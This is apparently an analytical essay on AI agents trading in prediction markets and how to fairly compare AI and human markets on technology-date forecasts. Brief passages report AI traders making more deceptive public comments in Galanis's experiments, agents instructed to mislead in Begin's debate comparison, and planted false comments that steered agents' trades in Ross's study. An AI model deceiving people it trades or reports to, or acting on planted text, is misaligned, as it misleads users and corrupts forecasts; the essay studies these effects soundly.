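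ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts were truly skilled. This is the main reason Olas's 37% should not be compared with the 3.1%. The 37% is the share of agents that were in profit after a month, while the 3.1% is the share of accounts whose record is hard to explain by chance. Nobody has reported how many Polystrat agents have such a record.

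The largest claimed profit is from Preseen, whose founder told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes him and attributes such profits partly to speed and to the AI's ability to bet on hundreds of markets a week. The money had to double about every two weeks, so most of it must have gone into positions that paid off quickly, which makes the claim weak evidence about contracts that settle in 2030. The founder also said he couldn't repeat this, because his AI had already made the easiest trades and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. If so, AI traders have corrected some of Kalshi's prices, though probably few for distant dates.

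FutureSearch trades on its own forecasts. Schwarz says it has made hundreds of trades, but that its profits fluctuate too wildly to conclude much from them.

### Whether AI traders improve prices

None of the trading tests can show how AI traders affect prices. Zhang and colleagues say their agents' trades were too small to move the market. Arora and Malpani replayed past prices, and Ding and colleagues used imaginary bets.

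The best direct evidence is much older. *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets* (Nagar and Malone, 2011) compared laboratory markets of people, of software agents, and of both together. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions* (Nagar, 2012) describes the experiment in detail. Groups of 15 to 19 people, 351 in all, watched a video of an American football game that stopped just before each of 20 plays, then had three and a half minutes to trade on whether the team would run or pass. Ten neural-network agents also traded in half of each group's markets, and the people weren't told which half.

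The agents and the people had different information. The agents were given the number of attempts the team had used, how far it had to go and whether its last play had been a pass. They had also learned from the plays of an earlier game. The people could see how the players lined up.

| Traders | Brier score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.197 | 0.415 |
| Agents only | 0.172 | 0.349 |
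| People and agents | 0.150 | 0.350 |

Markets with both people and agents were clearly more accurate than markets with people alone. They also had a better Brier score, which penalizes large errors most, than agent-only markets, but the same average error. People may have stopped the agents from being badly wrong on unusual plays. The mixed markets had about ten more traders than the human-only markets, which could account for part of their advantage over people alone. Every group saw the same 20 plays, so the experiment covers only 20 different outcomes.

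The result suggests that AI traders would help most in forecasting technology dates if they had read documents that the human traders hadn't, and much less if they had read only the same news.

A few good AI traders could correct a market's price even if people outnumbered them, as long as they had enough money and the exchange let them use it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the traders in Kalshi's 2024 election markets were 86% male and half were under 30, but that their political preferences didn't bias the prices. It attributes this to traders who were out for profit. On PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, positions followed party loyalty more closely.

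The available evidence on technology contracts shows where an AI disagrees with the market, but not whether the AI is right. On 26 February 2026, FutureSearch compared its AI's forecasts with Kalshi's prices on 153 questions. Three of the four largest disagreements were about technology.

| Contract | Kalshi price | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX makes more than 12 launches in February | 6% | 45% |
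| xAI has a top-ranked AI model this year | 50% | 78% |
| OpenAI has a top-ranked AI model this year | 59% | 85% |

With two days of February left, the launch contract depended mostly on launches that had already happened. FutureSearch tells its system to skip contracts that settle within ten days, because close observers have an advantage on them, but the system did not skip this one. The xAI forecast relied largely on evidence that the company had already topped the leaderboard in January, which the AI thought would probably count under Kalshi's rules. A trader who acted on these forecasts would mainly have been betting on a launch count and the wording of a contract. Such bets can still make a price more accurate if the AI has read the rules more carefully than human traders have.

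### Why "human market" no longer describes these exchanges

Olas's founder told reporters that people on prediction markets already trade "alongside many machines". Outsiders can't easily tell how many, because an account looks the same whether a person or a program runs it, so the skilled winners Gomez-Cram identified could include both people and programs.

Software may influence prices more than its share of accounts would suggest. According to *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), 1% of the addresses that post standing offers account for 84.1% of the trading against such offers. Much of this trading is probably automated, because keeping offers up to date in many markets around the clock is impractical by hand. Polymarket displays the midpoint of the best standing bid and offer as the price, so programs could set the displayed price even if people make most of the decisions to buy and sell.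 Many of these programs may follow simple rules that don't involve forecasting the event.

AI traders make it harder to interpret comparisons between AI forecasts and market prices. Suppose human traders alone would produce prices with a Brier score of 0.20, and an AI forecaster scores 0.16. If AI traders then join the market and improve its score to 0.17, the forecaster's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01, even though the forecaster and the human traders are as accurate as before. If badly designed agents make prices worse, the forecaster's lead grows and the human traders seem less accurate than they are.

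Changes in accuracy over time are also hard to attribute to human traders or AI agents. Schwarz found that prices on useful questions stopped getting more accurate in early 2025. Human traders may have reached their limit, or the effects of good and bad agents may have cancelled out, and prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations. SciCast's record avoids this problem because it ended in 2015 and includes no trades by language models.

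Agreement between AI forecasts and market prices is also weaker evidence that either is right when AI systems trade in the market. In the World Cup test, the agents' probabilities of a win for the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting odds. If AI forecasters follow prices that other AI systems helped to set, their forecasts will match the prices even when both are wrong.

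AI traders can influence prices especially easily in technology contracts because so few people trade them. The Polymarket database lists 3,969 science and technology markets out of about a million, or 0.4%. When the 2026 Olympiad contract had attracted only $6,000 of trading, one AI account with a few thousand dollars could have set its price. If one had, comparing an AI forecast with that price would have meant comparing two AI systems.

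## Markets in which every trader is an AI agent

Under Scott Alexander's plan to fill play-money markets with bots, no people would trade, so the price would clearly come from the bots. But such a market is worth running only if its price is more accurate than a single bot's forecast. For that, the bots must have different information and be able to infer each other's information from their trades. Researchers tested both conditions in 2026, in laboratory markets on puzzles, general-knowledge questions and imaginary goods. None of these experiments included forecasts of technology dates.

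### Three agents with private clues

In the experiment by Galanis, three AI agents trade a contract on whether an imaginary company's profits will exceed one million. The answer depends on whether sales pass a target in each of three countries, with an independent 50% chance in each. At most difficulty levels, each agent knows the result for one country. All the agents know the rule that turns the three results into an answer, so an agent that could see all three results would know the answer.

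At the easiest level, the contract pays if at least two of the three countries pass, and all three do. The agents trade one after another under the logarithmic rule with $b=100$, from a starting price of, say, 50%. Agent A knows that country A passed, so the contract pays if at least one of the other two passed. The chance of that is three in four, so A buys until the price reaches 75%. If country A had failed, both of the others would have had to pass, and A would have sold until the price fell to 25%. Agent B can therefore tell from a price of 75% that country A passed. B knows that country B passed too, so it buys until the price is close to 100%, and agent C's information then adds nothing to the price.

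Agent A earns about £40.50 and agent B about £28.80. These add up to £69.30, the most an operator can lose with $b=100$, so the operator has spent its whole subsidy and received the right answer.

The other levels need longer chains of inference. The table shows what perfectly rational agents would do in three turns and the median market's final probability for the right answer.

| Level | The contract pays if | Actual results | Prices with perfect reasoning | Median probability on the right answer |
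|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two pass | all pass | 75%, 100%, 100% | almost 100% |
| Medium | all three pass | C fails | 25%, 50%, 0% | almost 100% |
| Hard | all three pass | all pass | 25%, 50%, 100% | 73% |
| Very hard | exactly two pass | all pass | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% |

At the hardest level, each agent knows the results for the two countries other than its own, and the contract pays only if exactly one of the three countries failed. Agent A sees two passes, so the contract pays only if country A failed. A doesn't know that result and leaves the price at 50%. The other agents can infer that countries B and C didn't both fail, because A would then have sold until the price was zero. Agent B also sees two passes and leaves the price at 50%. If B had seen that country C failed, it would have concluded that country B passed, known the answer, and moved the price. Because B didn't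 move the price, agent C can infer that country C passed. C already knows that the other two passed, so it sells until the price is zero.

This is a version of a well-known riddle about people who can see each other's hats but not their own. The models described the riddle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it, but none seems to have recognized it while trading.

Economic theory predicts that fully rational traders would reach the right price at all four difficulty levels. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026, with 12 teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Over all levels, the mean squared error of the final price was 0.266, slightly worse than leaving the price at 50%. The medians look better because many markets were almost exactly right, but others ended up nearly certain of the wrong answer, including 30.3% of those at the hardest level. Agents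 lost £46 each on average, whereas perfect reasoning would have earned them £25. An operator who had set aside money to pay for information would instead have made a profit from these agents.

Letting the agents trade for nine rounds instead of three didn't help significantly, and neither did telling them to plan ahead or letting them post public comments. In their comments, the agents were more open about their clues in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible final rounds, even when they knew the market would continue. Agents A and B, whose last turns came earlier, were little or no more open on those turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the agents first read what had and hadn't worked before. Prices were no more accurate, and the agents' comments became more deceptive.

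Many technology milestones resemble the hard level. To open on time, a fusion plant might need the magnets to arrive, the regulator to grant a licence and the investors to keep paying. If three AI traders each knew that a different one of these conditions would be met, the plant would be certain to open on time, but Galanis's median market would have priced that outcome at 73%. The agents did better at the medium level, where one condition fails. That doesn't show that AI markets are good at spotting delays, because the agent with the bad news always traded last and knew the answer without needing the price.

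### Newer models and human reasoning

In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The table shows the share of markets whose final price was within ten percentage points of the truth.

| Level | Four most capable teams, January | Newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
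| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models improved on everything except the hardest puzzle. On that puzzle, two thirds of their markets ended close to 50%, and only 10.4% ended close to the wrong answer, about a third of the share for all the January teams. This would improve the Brier score, but a price of 50% doesn't help readers predict the outcome.

People also find this kind of reasoning hard. Galanis cites a 2015 study by the economist Terri Kneeland, who estimated that 93% of people act rationally, but that only 44% reason three steps deep about each other and only 22% reason four steps deep. In earlier laboratory work on the hat riddle, most people solved the simplest case, but far fewer solved the longer ones. Galanis concludes that AI agents have roughly the same limit as people. No people traded in Galanis's markets, so this conclusion compares AI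 agents in one game with people in others.

Human markets don't pool private knowledge completely either. Galanis also cites a 2021 analysis by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth of 664 laboratory markets, which found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information. The AI agents' failures at the harder levels therefore don't prove that people would have done better.

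### What a crowd of copies is worth

Galanis gave each agent information that the others didn't have. AI agents forecasting fusion power, however, would mostly search the same websites, and copies of one model would tend to interpret them in the same way. Begin and colleagues measured how much accuracy a crowd loses when its members make the same mistakes.

The ten agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and each chose between a true and a false answer to 50 questions. The researchers scored each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, then calculated the correlation between each pair of agents' scores. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 means that both are wrong on the same questions. The average correlation was about 0.70.

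A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation, $\rho$, into an effective number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

If the errors of $N$ forecasters each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2\,(1+(N-1)\rho)/N$. An average of $N_{\text{eff}} = N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent forecasters would have the same variance. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, this gives $10/5.5$, or about 1.8 independent forecasters.

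| Error correlation | Ten agents count as | A thousand agents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

As the crowd grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches a limit of $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large crowd is equivalent to at most two independent agents. This limit weakens Buterin's hope that thousands of cheap agents will improve a price, unless those agents differ from each other.

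The results were in line with what the formula suggests. Markets with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents answered between 66% and 70% of the questions correctly, while a single agent answered 70.2% correctly. Begin and colleagues say that the ten-agent market, at 67.6%, failed to match a single agent. But the margin of error was about five percentage points in either direction, so it is safer to conclude that adding copies of the agent brought no visible benefit.

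### A surprise that every model misses

Suppose the evidence justifies a 40% chance that an AI milestone will arrive by next year, but every agent's forecast is 25 points too low because it learned from outdated text that progress is slow. Each agent also makes an error of its own, typically about 10 points too high or too low. Averaging the forecasts of a hundred agents shrinks the individual errors to about one point but leaves the shared error unchanged, so the price settles near 15%. If the milestone then arrives, the market's Brier score is 0.72, twice the 0.36 that a 40% forecast would have received.

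Most of the agents' forecasts would fall between 5% and 25%, which could also mislead observers into seeing a consensus of a hundred forecasters.

In a market open to people, an engineer who had seen the new system work could buy at 15 cents and push the price up. In an all-AI market, no trader would have the engineer's information unless someone gave it to an agent. Including people doesn't guarantee an accurate price, since top human forecasters made the same kind of mistake about the Millennium Prize problems as AI forecasters did. But excluding them removes one way of correcting the price before the event.

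The formula uses an average correlation over many questions, so it can't be used to predict a particular surprise. Agents whose errors are nearly independent on elections might still all be wrong about the same breakthrough. Several contracts on AI progress would then be mispriced at the same time.

### Why the agents err together, and what helps

Companies usually finish training a chatbot by showing it pairs of answers and adjusting it to favour the one in each pair that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues suspected that this makes models converge on the same answers, so they compared versions of models saved before and after direct preference optimization, a common form of this training.

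| Model | Error correlation before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, small version | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, large version | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% |

The correlation between errors rose sharply after training in all three models. The rise in the Princeton model is partly suspect, because the earlier version was close to guessing, and guesses are naturally uncorrelated. The two Tulu models give better evidence, and in them training also made errors rarer. The study didn't test whether ten independent but worse agents would produce a worse price. If they did, an operator would gain little by going back to the earlier versions.

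Other remedies change how the agents run. Raising a setting that makes a model's answers more random cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 without hurting accuracy much, but raising it further made the agents worse. Assigning roles such as sceptic or subject expert reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Using different models reduced it from 0.68 to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4, still only a small crowd. Combining models isn't enough to match people either, since Douven's average of 15 models, made without any trading, had about twice the Brier score of a human market.

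Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate in which the agents read each other's arguments before answering. With nine honest agents and one instructed to mislead, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With one honest agent and nine misleading ones, debate fell to 44.0% and the market only to 59.6%, perhaps because agents had to risk money to mislead the market but not to mislead a debate. An operator who trusts every agent might therefore get more accurate answers from debate. There is more reason to make agents stake money in a public market that anyone's bots can enter.

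The correlation of 0.70 may not apply to technology forecasts. The questions come from a test designed around common misconceptions, which models trained on similar text are likely to share. The agents were small models that were almost always 90–100% confident, whatever their accuracy. If current models with search tools forecast fusion or rocket milestones, their errors could be more strongly or more weakly correlated.

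### When shared information helps a market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a similar degree of correlation among seven different models that responded to 64 trading situations. The researchers removed the part of each trade that responded to a wrong price and measured the variance of the remainder. Averaging many models could reduce this variance only from 0.021 to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging two independent traders.

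The correlation was stronger between more capable models, and two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies. Begin and colleagues found a benefit from mixing models, but they compared different models with exact copies of one, so the two results need not conflict. An operator therefore has reason to avoid copies, but can't assume that buying models from several companies will make the agents' errors independent. The finding about capability is tentative because the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them.

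Agents that think alike can still produce an accurate price if they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI agents that received a fairly reliable estimate of this value. The more AI agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The models that traded most aggressively against a wrong price had the smallest gaps.

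The researchers then added eight comments to what every agent read, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When AI agents were the only traders, the average gap grew to five to seven times what random traders alone produced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

The accurate case gives only limited support for all-AI markets, because the agents received an estimate close to the answer, which left them little to learn from each other, and they competed against random traders instead of people. No one can give traders a similarly close estimate of when fusion power will arrive. The false comments more closely resemble a real danger, the planted text that Buterin warned about.

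### Auctions that stall

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find a fair price through an order book. It copied a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in which people traded an imaginary good. In the AI version, 11 buyers each have a private maximum price and 11 sellers each have a private minimum, with limits from $0.75 to $3.25. Theory predicts six trades a round at about $2.00, and Smith's human traders came close to that after a few rounds.

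The table shows how widely prices scattered around the predicted price, as a percentage of that price, and what share of the possible profit the traders earned.

| Traders | Scatter in round 1 | Scatter in round 5 | Possible profit realized in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

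The smallest model did best, though Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare sizes. GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent, each waiting for the other side to give in, until the round ended. They averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round. More turns might have allowed more trades.

This experiment tests bargaining more than forecasting, because every trader knows exactly what the good is worth to it. But if agents with different forecasts also waited for a better price when trading a technology contract through an order book, the contract would rarely trade and its displayed price would reflect little of what they know. An automated market maker, like the one Galanis used, avoids this problem.

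AI agents sometimes trade well through an order book. Those in Maresca's experiment on interest came close to the right price, but each had good evidence of its own and didn't need to learn from the others. Galanis also cites a 2025 experiment by Thomas Henning and colleagues in which AI traders kept an asset near its true value, in a set-up where people regularly create price bubbles. The agents in these two studies didn't show the enthusiasm that human traders do, which could be an advantage in pricing a Mars landing, but neither study shows that they can combine scattered knowledge about one.

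### Olas agents on the Omen market

The largest running example is Olas Predict, a collection of agents that has traded on Omen, a blockchain-based prediction market, since July 2023. Olas describes its system as "eliminating human participation". *The Prediction Agent Economy*, an undated article by one of the project's founders, explains what each of the system's four kinds of agent does.

Market creators write questions about current events, open the contracts and supply the initial money. When trading agents notice a new contract, they pay a research agent for a probability and a measure of its confidence. They use both to place a bet. Over time, the trading agents are meant to learn which research agents give the best answers. When the outcome should be known, closing agents pay research agents to look it up and then settle the contract.

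When AI agents research both the forecasts and the outcomes, they may make the same mistake in both, a risk that human-run exchanges can largely avoid. Suppose a contract covers whether a company will demonstrate a working fusion magnet by June, and a research agent mistakes a press release about a planned test for a report of a successful one. If the agent that settles the contract relies on the same kind of research, it may settle it as Yes, and the mistaken forecast will be recorded as correct.

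*The Prediction Agent Economy* suggests treating agreement on Yes by 90% of the trading agents as a strong signal. That would be reasonable if the agents were independent. However, Olas says in *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) that its standard trading agent for Omen uses GPT-4.1, so many of the traders may rely on the same model and the same few research agents. Nobody has published the correlation between their errors, but if it were 0.7, the 362 agents active on 14 June 2026 would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent agents.

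Frequent trading by AI agents isn't strong evidence that their trades contain useful information. Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) reports about 521,000 transactions in 30 days from an average of 375 agents a day, or about 46 per agent per day. The count includes payments for research and the collection of winnings, not only bets. The project's cryptocurrency rewards have also depended on daily activity, so an agent could be worth running even if its bets lost money.

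### What a 79% hit rate can show

In November 2024, Olas (2024) claimed that these agents were 79% accurate but didn't explain how it calculated this. Its 2026 update reports an average accuracy of 68% over 30 days, defined as the share of the agents' predictions that were correct. The company has tracked this measure daily only since late 2025, so the two figures may not measure the same thing, and the difference doesn't prove that the agents got worse.

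Neither figure measures how accurate the market price is, although an accurate price is what an all-AI market is supposed to provide. If 300 agents bet on one easy question and five on a difficult one, the easy question may count 60 times as much. The hit rate also depends on how often the obvious answer is right. In one season of Metaculus's bot tournament, always answering No would have been right 80% of the time. Olas gives no comparable figure for Omen.

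A hit rate also ignores how confident a forecast is. A 5% chance and a 45% chance that a fusion plant opens by 2035 both count as predicting No. This matters a great deal for distant milestones, because a date ladder consists largely of such probabilities.

Forecasting current events well also takes different skills from forecasting technology milestones. *The Prediction Agent Economy* gives the example of an Omen question about who will win a presidential debate on Friday night. An agent can search for the latest polls and commentary, and its owner finds out within days whether it was right. A question about fusion in 2040 has neither advantage. Olas offers developers a backtest on older questions, but these had settled by 2022, and Olas warns that the models may have seen the answers in training.

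Outsiders can't easily check the claim that no people are involved in these markets. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of AI investment agents on blockchains, found that most of the so-called agents it examined didn't trade autonomously. It points out that blockchains record what an agent did but not who or what initiated the action. One of the Olas founders conceded in *The Prediction Agent Economy* that the system wasn't yet fully autonomous.

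No independent study appears to have tested the accuracy of Omen's prices, and no all-AI market appears to have a published record on settled technology questions. The evidence that AI agents trading together can forecast technology dates therefore comes only from experiments on other subjects.

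## What a fair comparison needs

Nobody has run a human market and an all-AI market on the same technology dates, so people compare them using scores from tests with different questions, years and forecast horizons. Even a single market's record on dates is misleading if it includes every milestone that has settled so far.

### Early arrivals fill the record

Suppose traders give each of ten milestones a median arrival date of 2030 and a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If three of them arrive in 2026, that is exactly what the traders forecast. But a researcher who averages the errors on settled milestones will see three arrivals, each four years before its median date, and conclude that traders expected the technology much too late. The average leaves out the other seven milestones, which could balance it, because they have no arrival dates yet.

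Lehmann (2025) names this problem in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* and lists technological milestones among the events it affects. Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact chance that each of 100,000 events would happen by its deadline. The forecaster's probabilities seemed too low when scored partway through, on only the events that had settled by then. The error vanished once every deadline had passed.

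The bias also appears in real data. Of 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had settled on Metaculus by August 2024, only 35 had deadlines after that month, and those had settled early because the event had already happened. For a given forecast, including them raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record. The distortion would be larger in a collection of technology contracts, where distant deadlines are common.

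The remedy is to score every deadline contract whose date has passed, whether or not the milestone was reached. Suppose another market had given the same ten milestones a 60% chance of being reached by the end of 2026.

| Brier score on | Market that said 30% | Market that said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The three milestones that arrived | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| All ten milestones | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Counting only the arrivals makes the worse market look three times as accurate.

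The same rule temporarily excludes some settled contracts. If a contract on arrival by 2030 pays out in 2026, it shouldn't count until 2030, because similar contracts that will settle as No are still open. Manifold's contract on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem before 2030 is an example. A date ladder wastes less information, since a contract for the end of 2026 on the same milestone could count as soon as 2026 ends. For this reason, Lehmann recommends collecting forecasts for a range of dates.

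Early settlement also reveals answers in backtests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" from a set of questions that had settled by January 2024. An AI that knows the question has settled can infer that the answer is Yes. This shortcut was possible for at least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% in another.

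### How many questions it takes

Suppose two markets price the same contracts, and one is better by 0.02 on the Brier score. The number of contracts needed to detect this is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores on a single contract. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With $d=0.02$ and $s=0.15$, the answer is about 440.

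One would expect a standard deviation of 0.15 if the two markets' probabilities typically differ by 15 points. Suppose one market's probability is 50% and the other's is 65%. If the milestone arrives, the second market's score is better by about 0.13, and if it doesn't, worse by about 0.17. If the true chance is 65%, the second market's score is better by 0.0225 on average. A lead of 0.02 is therefore roughly what a market would have if its probability were correct every time the two differed by 15 points, and the chance variation on any one contract is about seven times as large.

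The calculation depends on both markets pricing the same contracts. A surprising outcome then hurts both scores and largely cancels out of the gap between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons for AI systems in general. If the markets price unrelated contracts and each market's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, each market needs about 1,570 contracts instead of 440.

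Even 500 questions can be too few to reliably detect a small difference in accuracy. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave an AI forecaster extra research on 500 questions, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. They call the improvement significant, but the extra research helped in only 94.4% of random resamplings of the questions, just short of the usual 95% standard. That result implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 in the per-question score differences, so reliably detecting a gap of 0.009 would take about 1,550 questions.

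The required number of contracts rises further when the questions are related. If contracts come in groups of ten and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the number rises by a factor of $1+9\times0.05=1.45$, to about 640. Miller found a much stronger effect in a reading test with many questions on each passage, where the true margin of error was three times what a researcher would get by treating the questions as independent.

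For AI milestones, groups of ten contracts are probably too small, because one new model can pass a mathematics test, a software test and a cybersecurity test in the same month. Suppose the AI market prices 20 such milestones 15 points above the human market. If AI ability jumps and most of them resolve Yes, the AI market beats the human market on nearly all of them, and in a slow year it loses on nearly all of them. The 20 contracts therefore mostly test one forecast about the pace of AI. If all 440 contracts belonged to one group with a correlation of 0.05, they would provide only as much evidence as about 19 independent contracts, by the same formula that limits the value of a crowd of AI copies.

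Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with the 2024 American presidential election, which affected many questions about 2025. A forecaster who assumed one winner would have had about an even chance of an excellent score, so the top system in a ranking of many AI systems may have just made a lucky guess. They recommend testing over several separate periods, with forecasts starting from a different date each time.

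### Matching the conditions

Both markets need contracts with identical wording, since prices on the Olympiad contracts differed widely despite similar titles. Differences in subject also matter. Servan-Schreiber found that Polymarket has a better average Brier score than Kalshi, but that weighting both exchanges by Hypermind's mix of subjects puts Kalshi slightly ahead, at 0.151 to Polymarket's 0.155. He concludes that a decisive comparison of the exchanges would need time-stamped prices on identically worded questions, and that no such data are available.

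The researcher should also take both prices at the same moment. For 3,175 questions, Dominus compared market prices from the day ForecastBench's forecasts were due with prices from ten days earlier. The newer prices scored 0.0767 and the older ones 0.0843. Ten days of news therefore improved the score by 0.0076, more than a third of the 0.02 difference that the trial is meant to detect. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, the extra research was done two days after the original, so a little of its benefit may have come from newer information.

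A fair comparison needs equal access to news, so people and AI agents should be able to search the same public sources over the same period. People should still be able to use what they know from their jobs, since that knowledge is one of the main reasons for having a human market. They will also consult chatbots, and a ban would be hard to enforce. A more practical rule lets them use AI for research but requires them to make every trade themselves.

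Neither market's traders should see the other's prices. Paleka and colleagues point out that people had been betting on a Manifold question about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad, and explaining their reasons, since May 2023. An AI that finds such a page can match the human market by copying it. Blocking one website isn't enough, because prices also appear in news articles. The simplest solution is to choose milestones that no public market covers, which are also where Buterin most wants AI traders.

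The operator should fix the AI models and their instructions before anyone writes the questions, so that developers can't adjust an agent to suit the questions. Fixing the model version also limits leaks, because a model can't have learned in training about events after its release. The stated cutoff of its training data is less reliable. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a meeting held that November, though it may have guessed from earlier reports.

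### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench can't follow all these rules, because its superforecasters and AI systems answered different questions, so it adjusts each score for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{adjusted score}=B_i-\gamma_i+\bar\gamma,$$

where $B_i$ is the forecaster's Brier score on question $i$, $\gamma_i$ is the question's difficulty and $\bar\gamma$ is the average difficulty.

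On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a question taken from a market by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For questions generated from data series, it fits a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. A question that even good forecasters get wrong is rated as hard, so ForecastBench penalizes a bad score on it less.

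ForecastBench index scores from different dates aren't comparable, because they depend on the average question difficulty, which changes as new questions settle. Dominus works through the superforecasters' result on 57 market questions. Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they were better by 0.0173. Subtracting this from the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, or 75.6 on the 100-point index. The same forecasts had scored 80.3 four months earlier, when the average difficulty was lower.

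In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, rankings based on adjusted scores were much more accurate than those based on plain Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking compared with 0.64. The method is weaker when forecasters have no questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters share none, so they are compared through other models that share questions with each. Dominus also found that forecasters do better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market. The mix of questions can therefore still affect adjusted scores, though this effect was tiny for the superforecasters.

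A trial with identical contracts doesn't need the adjustment, because the questions are equally difficult for both markets. It should also compare Brier scores rather than index points. On a single question, the index measures absolute error, so a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, first said that the index rewards honesty as the Brier score does, then corrected this in March 2026.

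### Whether anyone can write enough questions

Past efforts fall far short of 440 settled technology questions. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of the 111 questions had clearly settled by June 2023. The questions ran on both Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Hypermind, a market. This was a rare chance to compare the two, but Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* had only 38 settled questions three years after that tournament began, and they covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as technology.

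AI can now write questions much faster. The system that Bosse and colleagues described in January 2026 started with 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from them, and other agents rejected those that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle. Removing duplicates then left 1,499 questions, all due to settle by the end of 2025. Three AI agents looked up each answer, and the system used a fourth, based on a different model, when they disagreed.

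An expert checked 100 of the rulings and found four errors, which suggests an accuracy of about 95%, with a plausible range from 90% to 98%. Two of the errors confused Yes with No, and two involved questions that should have been void. Even a few reversed rulings make it harder to detect which market is better. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance, and one market prices it at 20% and the other at 35%. If 2% of rulings are reversed, the better market's average lead falls from 0.0225 to 0.0189, and detecting it takes almost 50% more contracts. Reversed rulings make rare events look more common, so they penalize a market that correctly gave a low price.

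Such errors are especially likely for obscure technical events. An agent that finds no report of an event tends to rule No, even though the event may have happened without being reported, as could easily be the case with a test at a private laboratory.

Few of the 1,499 questions were about technology. FutureSearch, which built the system, says they cover "news, business, and technology", but none of the paper's 12 subject groups is about AI or technology in general. The closest group, on commercial space launches and regulation, has 58 questions (3.9% of the total), including one about production limits on Boeing's 737 MAX. Other groups may contain a few more technology questions. ForecastBench had a similar share, with 259 science and technology questions out of 6,402, according to a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce.

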